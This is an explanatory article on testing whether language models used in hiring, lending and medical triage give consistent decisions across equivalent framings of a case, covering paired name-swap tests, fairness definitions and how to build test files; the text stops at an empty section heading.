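# Consistency of high-stakes language model decisions across equivalent framings of the same case

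## Framings, paired tests and decisions by language models

Large language models are programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Organisations use them, or are considering using them, to help screen job applicants, assess loans and decide which patients need care first. Anything in the written file given to a model can affect its answer, including details that should not, such as an applicant's name, the spelling, or whether the file states the chance of success or the chance of failure. Researchers test for this fault by giving a model the same facts twice, in different words, and comparing the decisions.

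In an invented loan file, the applicant wants $12,000 for a delivery van, earns $3,900 a month, pays $640 a month on existing debts and has missed one payment in three years. In the lender's records, 92 of every 100 borrowers with this profile repaid in full. In the original version, the applicant is named Emily Walsh, her covering letter is in tidy business English, and the summary line reads "92% chance of full repayment". Three other versions each change one of these details. In the first, she is named Lakisha Washington. In the second, her letter is written in short, blunt sentences with a few spelling mistakes. In the third, the summary line reads "8% chance of not repaying in full".

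Income, debts, payment history and odds are the same in all four versions, so a consistent lender approves all four or declines all four. Consistency does not show that a decision is right, since a model that declined every applicant would be perfectly consistent but useless. Someone might fairly object that a careless letter is itself evidence about a borrower, so a tester has to state a rule about what is relevant before running any tests.

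### The basic terms

A *case* is the set of facts that ought to settle the decision about one person, however they are written. A *framing* is a written version of a case, including its wording, order, style and any names or labels. Framings are *equivalent* when they should lead to the same decision under the stated rule about what is relevant. An *identity cue* is a detail that signals a person's group, such as the applicant's name. A *paired test* gives a model two framings of one case that differ in a chosen feature and compares the decisions. A model has *framing invariance* if its decisions, or the probabilities behind them, stay the same across equivalent framings.

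Suppose a tester runs N pairs of loan files, each pair with one White-sounding and one Black-sounding name. Let b be the number of pairs in which only the White-sounding version gets the loan, and c the number in which only the Black-sounding version does. Then:

flip rate = (b + c) / N

directional gap = (b − c) / N

With 1,000 pairs, if b = 60 and c = 60, the flip rate is 12% and the gap is zero. If b = 20 and c = 0, the flip rate is 2% and the gap is 2 percentage points, with all 20 lost loans falling on the same group. The gap can never be larger than the flip rate, so a model that never flips when the name changes has no gap. A model with no gap may still flip often, because flips in opposite directions cancel out.

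These numbers support two complaints, one about fairness and one about reliability. When all 20 lost loans fall on applicants with Black-sounding names, those applicants can object that the lender treats their group worse. When the flips split evenly, neither group is worse off overall, but the decision still depended on the applicant's name in 120 cases. Some of those flips may be discrimination in both directions that cancels out. Others may be instability that any small edit would have triggered, and applicants from any group can object to that unreliability.

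Priest (2026), in *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, measured both group differences and the instability of individual decisions, using complaints by US consumers about financial firms. Two language models rewrote the complaints in the styles of people of different ages, regions, educations and social classes, with instructions to keep every fact. Three automated systems then chose a remedy for each version. The rate of monetary remedies differed between groups by at most half a percentage point. However, two versions of the same complaint received different monetary decisions between 2.6% and 6.3% of the time, which a comparison of group rates alone would not reveal. Priest calls this *arbitrariness*, meaning instability of individual decisions under changes that should not matter, whether or not any group gains.

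### Two older lines of research

Economists built the paired test to study employers. *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004) describes how Bertrand and Mullainathan sent 4,870 invented résumés in reply to more than 1,300 newspaper job adverts in Boston and Chicago. They took distinctively White and Black first names from Massachusetts birth records, then asked people in public places in Chicago what race each name suggested. They dropped names such as Maurice and Jerome, which are statistically distinctive but which many people do not associate with a particular race. Most adverts received two stronger and two weaker résumés, with one of each under a Black-sounding name. They assigned the names to résumés at random, so a difference in callbacks could only come from the names.

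Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with White-sounding names and 6.45% of those with Black-sounding names, a gap of 3.2 percentage points. Getting one callback took about ten applications for the first group and about fifteen for the second. The economists estimated that a White-sounding name increased an applicant's chance of a callback by the same amount as eight more years of experience. A stronger résumé raised the callback rate from 8.5% to 10.8% for White-sounding names, but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for Black-sounding names.

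The same data can also be counted by advert. About 88% of employers treated the two groups equally, mostly by calling nobody. Another 8.4% favoured the White-sounding applicants, and 3.5% favoured the Black-sounding ones. The sum of the last two figures is not a flip rate, because the four résumés sent to an employer had different contents and some employers may have preferred the better one.

Kline, Rose and Walters, in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, repeated the exercise in 2022 on a scale large enough to compare individual companies. They sent more than 83,000 applications to entry-level jobs at 108 of the largest US firms, with four pairs of applications for each job. Employers contacted 24% of the applicants within 30 days, and a distinctively Black name lowered the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage points. The penalty varied widely across firms, and the fifth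 that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost.

Across the 108 firms in their study, men and women were equally likely to hear back, but some firms favoured men and others favoured women. The gap between the sexes had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points across firms. An average can also hide opposite biases within a single model, which may favour women for one type of job and men for another.

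Psychologists have studied the effect of wording rather than group membership. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked students to imagine a disease that would kill 600 people and to choose between two programmes. The first would save 200 people for certain. The second offered a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Of 152 respondents, 72% chose the certain option. Another 155 respondents chose between the same programmes described in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die, which is the same outcome as saving 200. Under the second, there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the certain option. If the two groups were alike, at least half of the students would have chosen a different programme under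 the other wording.

Five years later, in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, Tversky and Kahneman called the violated rule the principle of invariance, which says that a person's preferences should not depend on how the options are described. They treat two descriptions as equivalent if the decision maker, on reflection, would see them as describing the same problem. They illustrated violations of the principle with a study of lung cancer treatments, in which 18% of respondents preferred radiation to surgery when the statistics were presented in terms of survival, compared with 44% when the same statistics were presented in terms of deaths. The effect was no smaller among experienced physicians than among clinic patients.

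In both traditions, experimenters could not easily test one person on two versions of the same case. An employer who received the same résumé under two names would notice, and a student who had just read about 200 survivors would recognise the 400 deaths. The experimenters therefore gave different versions to different people, or different résumés to the same employer, and inferred inconsistency from group percentages. With a language model, a tester can present both versions in separate conversations, with nothing carried over, and see directly whether the decision changes. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) did this in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* for 240 scenarios in health care, finance, education and careers, and law, pairing wordings such as "80% chance of success" and "20% chance of not succeeding".

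### How a language model produces a decision

A *prompt* is the text a user gives a model to respond to. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) applied the design of Kline and colleagues to fourteen models, using a typical prompt. It instructs the model to act as a hiring manager, presents a job posting and a candidate profile, and requires a one-word answer, "yes" or "no", on whether to invite the candidate to a phone screen. The profiles in each pair differ only in the candidate's first and last name.

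The model computes a score for every *token* (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, rather than retrieving a stored verdict. Software then converts the scores into probabilities and picks one token. Picking at random according to those probabilities is called *sampling*, and a setting called *temperature* controls how random the choice is. If z is a token's score and T is the temperature, the token's probability is exp(z/T) divided by the sum of the same expression over all tokens. For example, if "yes" has a probability of 55% and "no" 45% at temperature 1, "yes" rises to about 60% at temperature 0.5. At temperature 0, the software always picks "yes".

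The results of a paired test depend heavily on sampling temperature. If changing a name lowers the probability of "yes" from 55% to 48%, the decision flips at temperature 0. At temperature 1, a single run of each version gives different answers about 50% of the time, but so do two runs of the unchanged file, so one run of each version provides almost no evidence that the name had an effect. A drop from 95% to 60% is five times as large but does not change the decision at temperature 0.

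Temperature 0 does not guarantee the same answer every time either. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical post from the AI company Thinking Machines, attributes the variation to rounding and batching. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change a sum. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0 instead of 0.1. A server processes requests from many users in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. Other people's requests can therefore slightly change the scores for one person's file. *Temperature Zero Is Not Determinism* (tianpan.co, 2026) reports that 1,000 identical requests to one large model at temperature 0 produced 80 different texts, and that all 1,000 texts were identical when software fixed the order of the arithmetic.

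Gao and colleagues set the temperature to 0 and describe each decision as deterministic. That is probably close to true for one-word answers, since the texts in the 1,000-request test first diverged at around the 103rd token. The answer could still change between runs for a file on which "yes" and "no" are almost equally likely.

Many newer models do not let testers choose the temperature. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* lists temperature among the settings that have no effect on Anthropic's model. In *GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user posted an error message stating that only the default temperature of 1 is allowed. Another thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, includes a message stating that token probabilities are not available for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. One participant did get some probabilities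 from GPT-5.1, however. Without the probabilities, a tester has to run each version many times and count the answers.

Some systems base decisions on a score. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) had models rate real applications for teaching jobs from 1 ("definitely do not hire") to 5 ("definitely hire"), then applied a cut-off. With the cut-off at 4, an applicant whose score drops from 5 to 4 still gets an interview, but one whose score drops from 4 to 3 does not. Other systems rank candidates by turning each résumé and the job description into lists of numbers, measuring how close the lists are, and passing the nearest candidates to a recruiter. In these systems, rewording a résumé can remove a candidate from the shortlist even when the score barely changes, if the next candidate is close behind.

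### Where organisations use such systems

The use of language models is most clearly documented in hiring. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026), most of whose authors work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup, describes software that reads résumés, ranks them and draws up shortlists as a "load-bearing component" of high-volume recruitment. Many of these systems are built around language-model technology. Gao and colleagues, citing a news report, write that virtually all Fortune 500 companies use Workday's screening software. In June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday must face class-action claims of discrimination against Black applicants, women and older workers. The claims are still allegations, and the screening software that Gao and colleagues call "AI-powered" may not use a language model of the kind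 they tested.

Accounts of how language models are used in lending and medical triage are more general. Priest describes language models as increasingly common in sorting and resolving consumers' financial complaints, a task related to lending, and cites earlier audits of models' loan recommendations. Zhang and colleagues point to applications in health care and finance in which a user asks whether to pursue a treatment or make an investment. Advising an individual in this way is different from triage, where a hospital decides which patients to treat first.

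Results from testing a general-purpose model with a researcher's prompt may not apply to a lender's product built on the same model, because the product has its own instructions, cut-offs and human reviewers. Gaebler and colleagues noted that some other recent studies had found disparities in the opposite direction to theirs, and concluded that auditors need to test models separately for each application.

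## Deciding which differences should not change the decision

Testers also have to decide which differences are relevant separately for each use of the model. Suppose that adding spelling mistakes to a covering letter changes a model's decision in 50 of 1,000 pairs. If the job is in a warehouse, most people would call those 50 flips errors. For a copy-editing job, the flips may be correct, and 50 may even be too few. The tester therefore has to decide whether spelling matters for the job before treating the 5% flip rate as evidence of a fault.

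The law partly settles which differences should not change a decision. Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act, quoted in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020), prohibits employment practices in which race, colour, religion, sex or national origin was "a motivating factor", even if other factors also played a part. The passage does not address spelling, tone or the order of a file, and it leaves open what it means for race or sex to be a factor. Computer scientists have proposed two general definitions of fairness that can help a tester think about both problems.

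### Treating similar people similarly

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, start from the principle that two people who are similar with respect to a task should be classified similarly. This is now known as *individual fairness*. They write it as an inequality:

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

Here x and y are two people, and M(x) gives the probability of each decision the system could make about x. D measures how far apart M(x) and M(y) are, and d measures how different the two people are for this task, from 0 (no relevant difference) to 1. One way to calculate D is to add up the absolute differences in probability for each decision and halve the total. If a lender approves x with a probability of 70% and y with a probability of 55%, D is 0.15. The lender has treated them fairly only if d is at least 0.15.

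Framing invariance is the special case in which d is zero, so the two sets of probabilities must be equal.

The inequality is simple, but Dwork and colleagues call justifying the measure d one of the most challenging parts of their framework. They want it to be public and open to revision, and they expect that a regulator would usually impose it or a civil rights organisation would propose it. They are sceptical of the company that makes the decisions. The same caution makes sense for paired tests, because a lender that writes its own list of relevant details can excuse almost any flip in its decisions.

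Nobody can score the relevant differences between every possible pair of applicants. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) proposes asking a panel of experts to score a small sample of pairs, while accepting that no sample can guarantee fairness for all pairs. Testing framings is easier because the tester only needs to decide which edits introduce no relevant difference.

A lender can satisfy individual fairness by giving everyone the same probability of approval, regardless of their finances, so Dwork and colleagues combine it with a separate measure of how useful the decisions are. Individual fairness also doesn't correct for unfair circumstances. If d counts income, and one group earns less because employers discriminate against it, a lender can treat people with similar incomes similarly and still reject far more of that group.

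### What the file would have contained

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, tried to deal with that second limit. Under their definition, a prediction about a person is fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to another group. In symbols, a predictor Ŷ is *counterfactually fair* if

P(Ŷ<sub>A←a</sub>(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ<sub>A←a′</sub>(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

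for every prediction y and every other group a′. A is the person's group, X is everything else recorded about them, and U stands for background factors that nobody recorded and that neither A nor X caused. The left side is the probability of prediction y for this person as they are. The right side is the probability for the same person if their group had been a′, with all the consequences that would have had for X. Working out those consequences requires a *causal model*, which is a set of equations describing how each fact about a person depends on the others.

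The loan file from the previous section shows how this differs from swapping a name. Suppose the applicant is Lakisha Washington, who is Black, and that discrimination by employers costs every Black worker in her trade $300 a month. Let A be 1 for a Black applicant and 0 for a White one, and let S be what she would earn without discrimination. Then:

income = S − 300A

Kusner and colleagues follow three steps from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. They first infer the unrecorded factor, S, from the file. She earns $3,900 and A is 1, so S is $4,200. They then set A to 0 and, finally, recalculate the file, which now shows an income of $4,200.

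Now suppose the lender approves anyone who earns at least $4,000. A tester who changes only the applicant's name leaves her income at $3,900, so the lender declines both versions and passes the paired test. The lender is still not counterfactually fair, because had she been White, she would have earned at least $4,000 and been approved.

A different lender might add $300 to the income of any applicant it takes to be Black. This lender treats her income as $4,200 in both the real and the imagined world, so it is counterfactually fair under this model. But it fails the name swap, because a file with an income of $3,900 and the name Emily Walsh gets no addition and is $100 short. Passing one test does not imply passing the other, because a name swap holds the rest of the file fixed, while a counterfactual comparison also changes whatever else in the file would have been different if the applicant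 had belonged to another group.

Removing the group from the file does not guarantee counterfactual fairness either. Kusner and colleagues imagine a world where aggressive drivers have more accidents and tend to prefer red cars. People of one race also like red cars more but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. A car insurer that ignores race and charges more for red cars will overcharge people of that race. A simple linear model that uses both race and car colour can separate the taste for red from aggressive driving, so that the insurer charges only for aggressive driving.

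The drawback of this approach is that it requires a causal model. The $300 in the example is an assumption, and no one can check what a particular applicant would have earned as a member of another group. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that infinitely many sets of equations can fit the same data, even data from experiments.

People also disagree about whether a lender should want such a rule. In *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024), Ricardo Silva, who co-wrote *Counterfactual Fairness*, discusses a loan to a business owner whose customers are prejudiced against the owner's ethnic group. Silva accepts that the risk of default is real and that the loan could leave the owner struggling with debt. A lender could add that its risk scores ought to match actual repayment rates in each group, a property known as calibration by group. Silva answers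 that the lender can still use an ordinary prediction to screen out extreme cases, and that governments or charities could cover part of the loss so that the owner does not bear all of it. A paired test cannot settle who should pay for losses caused by other people's prejudice.

### Whether equal approval rates would be enough

The causal model would be unnecessary if counterfactual fairness were equivalent to a simpler condition, such as *demographic parity*. This means that a system makes favourable predictions at the same rate for each group, which a lender can check by counting approvals. Demographic parity differs from a directional gap of zero because it compares the groups' actual applicants, whose incomes and debts may differ, rather than matched versions of the same case.

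Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) argue in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* that the two conditions are nearly the same. They prove that if the unrecorded factors are independent of the group, a counterfactually fair predictor has the same distribution of predictions in every group. For the other direction, they take any predictor that satisfies demographic parity and define its output as the unrecorded factor. A new predictor that repeats this factor does not depend on the group, so it is counterfactually fair. They acknowledge that this works because they start with only a predictor and can choose the causal model.

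Silva objects to that last move, because a calculated number can be statistically independent of applicants' group without being a real feature of the applicants. Silva's counterexample is a predictor that scores people by their position within their own group. Suppose a lender approves the better-paid half of Black applicants and the better-paid half of White applicants, so that the approval rates are equal. A Black applicant who earns more than 60% of the Black applicants gets the loan. If discrimination lowers every Black applicant's pay by the same amount, she would have held the same position among White applicants had she been White. If it affects some Black applicants much more than others, she might have been at the 45th percentile or the 80th. The lender cannot tell which from its data, since nobody appears in both groups.

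Silva also argues that counterfactual fairness does not always produce parity. The definition allows a predictor to use facts that the person's group did not cause, and some of those facts may still be more common in one group.

Silva has the better argument for auditing real decisions. A causal model is a claim about how applicants came to have their incomes, so an auditor can't choose one just because it makes the system pass. Rosenblatt and Witter's construction is still a useful warning, because a company that supplies its own causal model could certify any system with equal approval rates as counterfactually fair.

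### Whether race or sex can be changed alone

Both the name swap and the causal model seem to require that a tester can change a person's race or sex without changing anything else. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) states the usual test as whether someone would have been treated better if their race, and only their race, had been different. The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann and the philosopher Lily Hu argue that this test is based on a mistake about what race and sex are.

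Hu and Kohler-Hausmann object to the idea of such a change, not to the difficulty of carrying it out. They compare sex with being Catholic. A diagram might show being Catholic as a cause of attending Sunday Mass and believing that the Pope is infallible, but those practices and beliefs are part of what Catholicism is. If every Catholic replaced Mass with a Saturday service at a synagogue, it would make little sense to say that Catholicism had stayed the same and only one of its effects had changed.

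Hu and Kohler-Hausmann make the same argument about sex, using a study of graduate admissions at Berkeley. The university accepted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants, but the gap vanished within individual departments, because more women applied to the most competitive ones. The standard causal analysis treats choice of department as an effect of sex, separate from sex itself. They reply that the social pattern that makes mathematics a subject for men is part of what it means to be a man or a woman in that society. On their view, if an analyst removes all such patterns, what remains can't properly be called "sex".

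Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, applies the argument to résumé experiments like Bertrand and Mullainathan's. If a researcher gives a Black and a White applicant the same high school diploma, an employer may assume that the diplomas represent different educations, because many US cities have segregated schools of unequal quality. The researcher could name a mostly White school on both résumés, or an integrated one, or add a test score, but each of these also means something different depending on the applicant's race. Kohler-Hausmann still calls such experiments important and valuable. She argues that they reveal discrimination because they are built on a moral judgement that people who present themselves in this way ought to get the same result.

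In 2011, the statisticians Greiner and Rubin defended hiring experiments as measuring the effect of an employer *perceiving* an applicant as Black, which doesn't require changing the applicant's race. Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, agrees that this is closer to what the experiments do, but finds it too restrictive because it depends on identifying who perceived what and when. We can conclude that a hiring committee discriminated without knowing how many people sat on it. Weinberger instead proposes that the experimenter manipulates a *signal* of race. A name on a résumé can reveal discrimination because employers treat it as a sign of race, and an experimenter can change the name without changing anyone's race. Weinberger accepts that whether a particular detail counts as a signal of race is partly a social and moral question.

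This version suits language models well because a tester only has to show that the name is a recognised sign of race and that changing it changed the decision. The tester does not have to show that the model perceives anything.

*What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2024) replies to the defence based on perception by arguing that perceiving someone's race often includes forming beliefs about other things, such as their wealth or criminal record. A researcher who holds those things constant therefore measures only the part of the effect of perceived race that the researcher considers unfair, usually without saying so. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann ask researchers to state and defend two assumptions, one about what race is and one about what fair treatment requires given what race is. They do not conclude that testing is impossible.

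Silva rejects the broader argument that race is too complex to be a cause, calling it a "zombie". But Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's narrower demand is hard to reject, and a tester can meet it. In the diploma example, the tester can state in advance that an employer must not infer the quality of someone's schooling from their name. If the model then favors Emily over Lakisha, its decision breaks that rule, however it reached that decision. The tester should report only that changing these names changed these decisions. The test does not measure the total effect of being Black on getting a job, much of which happened before anyone wrote the résumé.

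*Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) points out that a tester can only change a patient's gender in a text by changing particular words, so a model may be reacting to the change in wording and not to the gender. Stating a good rule does not solve this problem. The tester needs to compare the effect of changing the gender with the effect of harmless rewording.

### When a difference is proper

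Ignoring a patient's sex can be a serious medical error. Yang and colleagues therefore excluded questions about conditions such as ovarian and prostate cancer before swapping patients' genders. A changed answer to those questions would have been correct, and a test that included them would wrongly count it as bias.

In 2025 Angelina Wang and colleagues turned this point into a test called *difference awareness*. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (Demir, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a set of multiple-choice questions that test whether a model can tell situations that call for equal treatment from those in which a difference between groups justifies a different answer. A model that ignored race and sex everywhere would do well on the equal-treatment questions and badly on the others. An ordinary paired test contains only equal-treatment questions, so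 it cannot detect that failure.

To train a model for invariance, Demir and colleagues had to separate differences that should change the response from those that should not, so they sorted pairs of prompts under three labels. A pair is *invariant* if both versions should get the same response, as with cooking instructions for a Black or a White user. It is *dependent* if a correct response has to take the difference into account, as with a request for notable female or male filmmakers. It is *agnostic* if either approach is acceptable, as with advice before a blind date.

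Demir and colleagues worked out the labelling policy with experts and had a language model apply it. Labelling a pair as dependent requires naming the specific content that should differ. Acceptable grounds include a version that is factually impossible, such as a pregnant man in most medical files, and a difference that changes a health risk. If the prompt does not contain enough information to decide, the pair is labelled agnostic. Of 2,582 pairs that differed in race or gender, 1,737 (67%) were invariant, 379 (15%) were dependent and 466 (18%) were agnostic. Demir and colleagues describe the labels as contestable moral claims, and chose not to release their scoring rubrics to avoid presenting them as the truth.

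Most of those prompts ask for advice or information, but the labels also work for decisions. For an invariant pair, any change in the decision beyond noise counts against the model. For a dependent pair, the tester writes down the correct decision for each version, and the model fails if its decision does not change to match. Agnostic pairs are not scored, although it is worth reporting how often the model changes its decision on them. The tester should assign all the labels before seeing any results, since it is easy to justify a flip after seeing it. Ideally, two people label the pairs separately, and any pairs they cannot agree on become agnostic.

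The following table applies the labels to six edits.

| Setting | Edit | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Change the applicant's name from Emily Walsh to Lakisha Washington | Invariant | The name has no bearing on the work, and the rule forbids guessing at schooling or background from it |
| Hiring | Add four spelling mistakes to a covering letter for a copy-editing job | Dependent | The job consists of finding such mistakes |
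| Lending | Replace "92% chance of full repayment" with "8% chance of not repaying in full", in a line that software fills in | Invariant | The odds are the same, and no person chose the wording |
| Lending | Add that the applicant was in hospital when she missed a payment | Agnostic | One lender may reasonably excuse the missed payment, and another may reasonably count only the payment record |
| Triage | Change the patient from a man to a woman in a file about a twisted ankle | Invariant | The urgency depends on the injury |
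| Triage | Change the patient from a man to a woman in a file about sudden lower abdominal pain at age 28 | Dependent | The doctor must now consider a pregnancy outside the womb, which can be an emergency |

The two triage edits change the same words, but only one of them should affect the decision. A tester therefore cannot label "changes of sex" once and reuse the answer, and has to label each edit for the particular file and decision. The copy-editing label would also change if the job were in a warehouse. Unlike the other edits, the hospital edit adds a fact. The two lenders disagree about whether that fact belongs to the case, so a tester working for one of them could replace "agnostic" with that lender's policy.

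### What a choice of words can reveal

The edit to the repayment odds should not change the decision, but only because software wrote the line. In 2006 the psychologists Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie argued that two logically equivalent descriptions, where one is true whenever the other is, can still give a listener different information because a speaker chose between them. People tend to call a glass half empty when it used to be full, so a listener who hears "half empty" can infer that the glass was probably full before.

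The same can happen in a loan file. Suppose a loan officer writes the summary line by hand, and has private doubts about half of all applicants. She can write either "92% chance of full repayment" or "8% chance of not repaying in full". She uses the positive wording nine times out of ten when she has no doubts, but only half the time when she has doubts. Out of 100 files, 30 will then have the negative wording, including 25 where she had doubts. The other 70 will have the positive wording, also including 25 where she had doubts. A reader who knows her habits can infer that she had doubts in 83% of the files with the negative wording and 36% of the files with the positive wording, although the stated odds are identical.

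A person who responds differently to two logically equivalent descriptions may be drawing a sensible inference about the speaker, which weakens the usual conclusion from framing experiments like Tversky and Kahneman's. A language model may have learned the same associations from human-written text, and it could apply them even to a line that software produced. The inference is then wrong, because there was no speaker whose doubts the wording could reflect.

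However, information is not always a legitimate reason for a decision. The officer's doubts may come from meeting the applicant or from the applicant's name. A lender could reasonably insist that she record her reasons openly and that nothing else in her phrasing count. Under that rule, the two wordings are equivalent even when she writes them herself. For any change of wording, a tester therefore has to decide whether someone's choice of words carries information in this setting and whether the decision maker may use it.

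A harder example is a patient who describes their symptoms and adds, "My family thinks it is nothing." This is more than a rewording because it adds other people's opinion. It may suggest that the patient looked well to people who know them, or that the patient was worried enough to seek help against their family's advice. These readings have opposite implications for how serious the symptoms are, and the patient does not say what the family saw.

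The right label depends on the content of the remark and the rest of the file. If the patient reports crushing chest pain that spreads to the left arm, those symptoms are enough to make the case urgent, and the family's opinion should not lower the priority, so the pair is invariant. If the patient reports only feeling tired for a week, a nurse might reasonably give the remark a little weight or none, so the pair is agnostic. If the remark includes a symptom that a witness observed, such as "my wife says I have been confused since this morning", the pair is dependent.

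Yang and colleagues warn that even small changes of wording in a clinical text can shift the emphasis or make the patient seem less reliable. A tester checking whether a model is too easily reassured should therefore add the family's remark only to files in which the symptoms already determine how urgent the case is. If the model then lowers the priority, the tester can call it a fault without deciding how much weight a family's opinion deserves.

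## Writing equivalent versions of a case

A tester can use a rule about relevance to decide which edits to make, but a careless edit can change more than intended. It helps to start with a base file and a separate list of the facts that should settle the decision. The tester then chooses what to change, writes the new version and checks it against the list before giving either version to the model. Each pair also needs a harmless rewording of similar size for comparison (the paraphrase baseline).

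### Templates or real files

The quickest base file to make is a template, a short invented profile with gaps for the name and other details. The tester controls every word, exposes nobody's private data and can publish the whole set. However, a few tidy profiles may not resemble the files that a lender or hospital receives. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested names in hiring, lending and triage with only 12 base profiles for each, and list this as a limitation. Templates can also make a model look more consistent than it is if every invented applicant is an obvious yes or no, so some profiles should be close to the cut-off.

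Gaebler and colleagues used the real résumés and interview transcripts of 801 applicants for teaching jobs in Texas. They replaced each applicant's name, title, pronouns and college throughout, picking the new college at random from three large Texas universities. They also removed details that could contradict the new identity, such as a mention of a husband or the location of a job held during college. Real files include the clutter that a working system has to handle, but removing every clue to the original identity is hard. Models could still infer race and gender from the redacted files, so a new name may conflict with traces of the old identity.

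A language model can also write the base files. Yashwant and colleagues had one write résumés without identity details, some suited to the job and some not, and then add those details in a second step. Including unsuited applicants is a good idea because without them, a tester can detect identity cues that lead a model to reject qualified people, but not cues that lead it to accept unqualified ones.

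The second step is less convincing. All nine variants in Yashwant and colleagues' example change at least two traits, although they say each variant changes only one. One variant turns a young man who lives nearby and speaks only French into an older woman who lives far away and also speaks English. If her score differed from his, nobody could tell which trait was responsible, and speaking English might be a real qualification for the job.

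### Choosing an identity cue

| Cue | Example | Advantage | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit label | Add "The applicant is a Black woman" | Leaves no doubt about the group | Few real files contain such a line, and a model may treat it more kindly than an indirect cue |
| Name | Change Emily Walsh to Lakisha Washington | Appears in most files and is easy to change | Also suggests class, age and other traits |
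| Pronoun or title | Change "he" to "she" and "Mr" to "Ms" | Signals gender with a very small edit | Does not signal race, and one missed pronoun makes the file contradict itself |
| Dialect or style | Rewrite a letter in African American English | Tests a cue that remains after someone removes the name | Changes many words at once and may change a fact |
| Background detail | Add membership of a Black students' society | Resembles the clues in real files | May be relevant to the decision in its own right |

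Different cues for the same group can lead to opposite conclusions. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compares names, dialect and explicit labels, and uses the direction found with most cues as the reference. A test with only one cue would have given the opposite direction in 32.4% of comparisons for race and 22.6% for gender. A tester should therefore start with the cue that will appear in the deployed system's inputs, add at least one other, and report the results for each cue separately.

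### What a name signals

People do not recognise all "Black names" equally well. Gaddis (2017), in *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?*, asked 7,881 people online which race or ethnicity they associated with various names. They answered "Black" 92% of the time for the quarter of Black names given by the least educated mothers, but only 60% of the time for the quarter given by the most educated. A tester can separate race from class by using names such as DaQuan and Jabari. In New York birth records, about 92% of the children with each name had Black mothers, but 13% of DaQuans' mothers had been to college, compared with 57% of Jabaris'.

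Surnames also affect whether people read a name as Black. People identified Black first names as Black 75% of the time when they saw no surname, 82.5% with a typically Black surname such as Washington, and 66.5% with a typically White one such as Walsh. A weak signal of race can hide discrimination. Gaddis describes three experiments on how employers treat graduates of for-profit colleges, which reached different conclusions about race. One found no racial discrimination, but it gave its Black applicants generic or White first names with Black surnames. Gaddis suggests that the choice of names may be part of the reason.

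Bertrand and Mullainathan found little evidence that employers inferred social class from names, but later surveys cast doubt on this. In *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class*, Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues (2022) collected about 152,000 judgements of 1,000 names. On average, Americans thought people with Black or Hispanic names had less education and lower incomes than people with White names. Telling respondents that someone had a state university degree did not remove the difference in perceived class between Black and White names. An Ivy League degree narrowed the difference but did not remove it.

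Crabtree and colleagues offer two ways to handle names that signal class as well as race. A researcher can treat assumptions about class as part of how racial discrimination works, or choose names that suggest similar classes. A tester applying a rule that forbids any inference from a name does not need to separate race from class, but needs names matched on class to claim that race alone changed the decision.

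Models may also respond to how common a name is or which generation it suggests. *Name-Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that every model it covers tended to favour names that were more popular and more strongly associated with women, older people and White people. Differences in token length may also confuse the comparison, because a rare name may be split into several tokens while a common one stays whole. *Nichelle and Nancy* (2023) examines this in three older models, including GPT-2, using 5,748 first names. The 2026 study found token length irrelevant in its analysis, so matching names on popularity and age seems more important than matching them on token length.

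If a study uses only one pair of names, such as "Emily" and "Lakisha", its result could come from something peculiar to one of those names. *AgentFairBench* (2026) uses five names for each combination of race and gender, and repeats the analysis leaving out one name at a time. It also gives men and women of the same race the same surnames where possible, so that changing the gender changes only the first name. Gaebler and colleagues used twenty full names per group.

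Testers can choose names from public databases. In *Signaling Race, Ethnicity, and Gender with Names*, Elder and Hayes (2023) provide ratings of perceived race for 1,000 first names, 336 of which are also rated on 26 other characteristics. The web tool *Validated Names Selection* covers 600 names rated for race, citizenship, income and education. These ratings describe what people perceive, and a model may have learned different associations. Gaebler and colleagues therefore asked the models to state each applicant's race and gender, and in most cases the answers matched the intended group more than 90% of the time. If a model cannot identify the group from the name, finding no gap is weak evidence that it treats that group the same as others.

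### Rewriting a text in another voice

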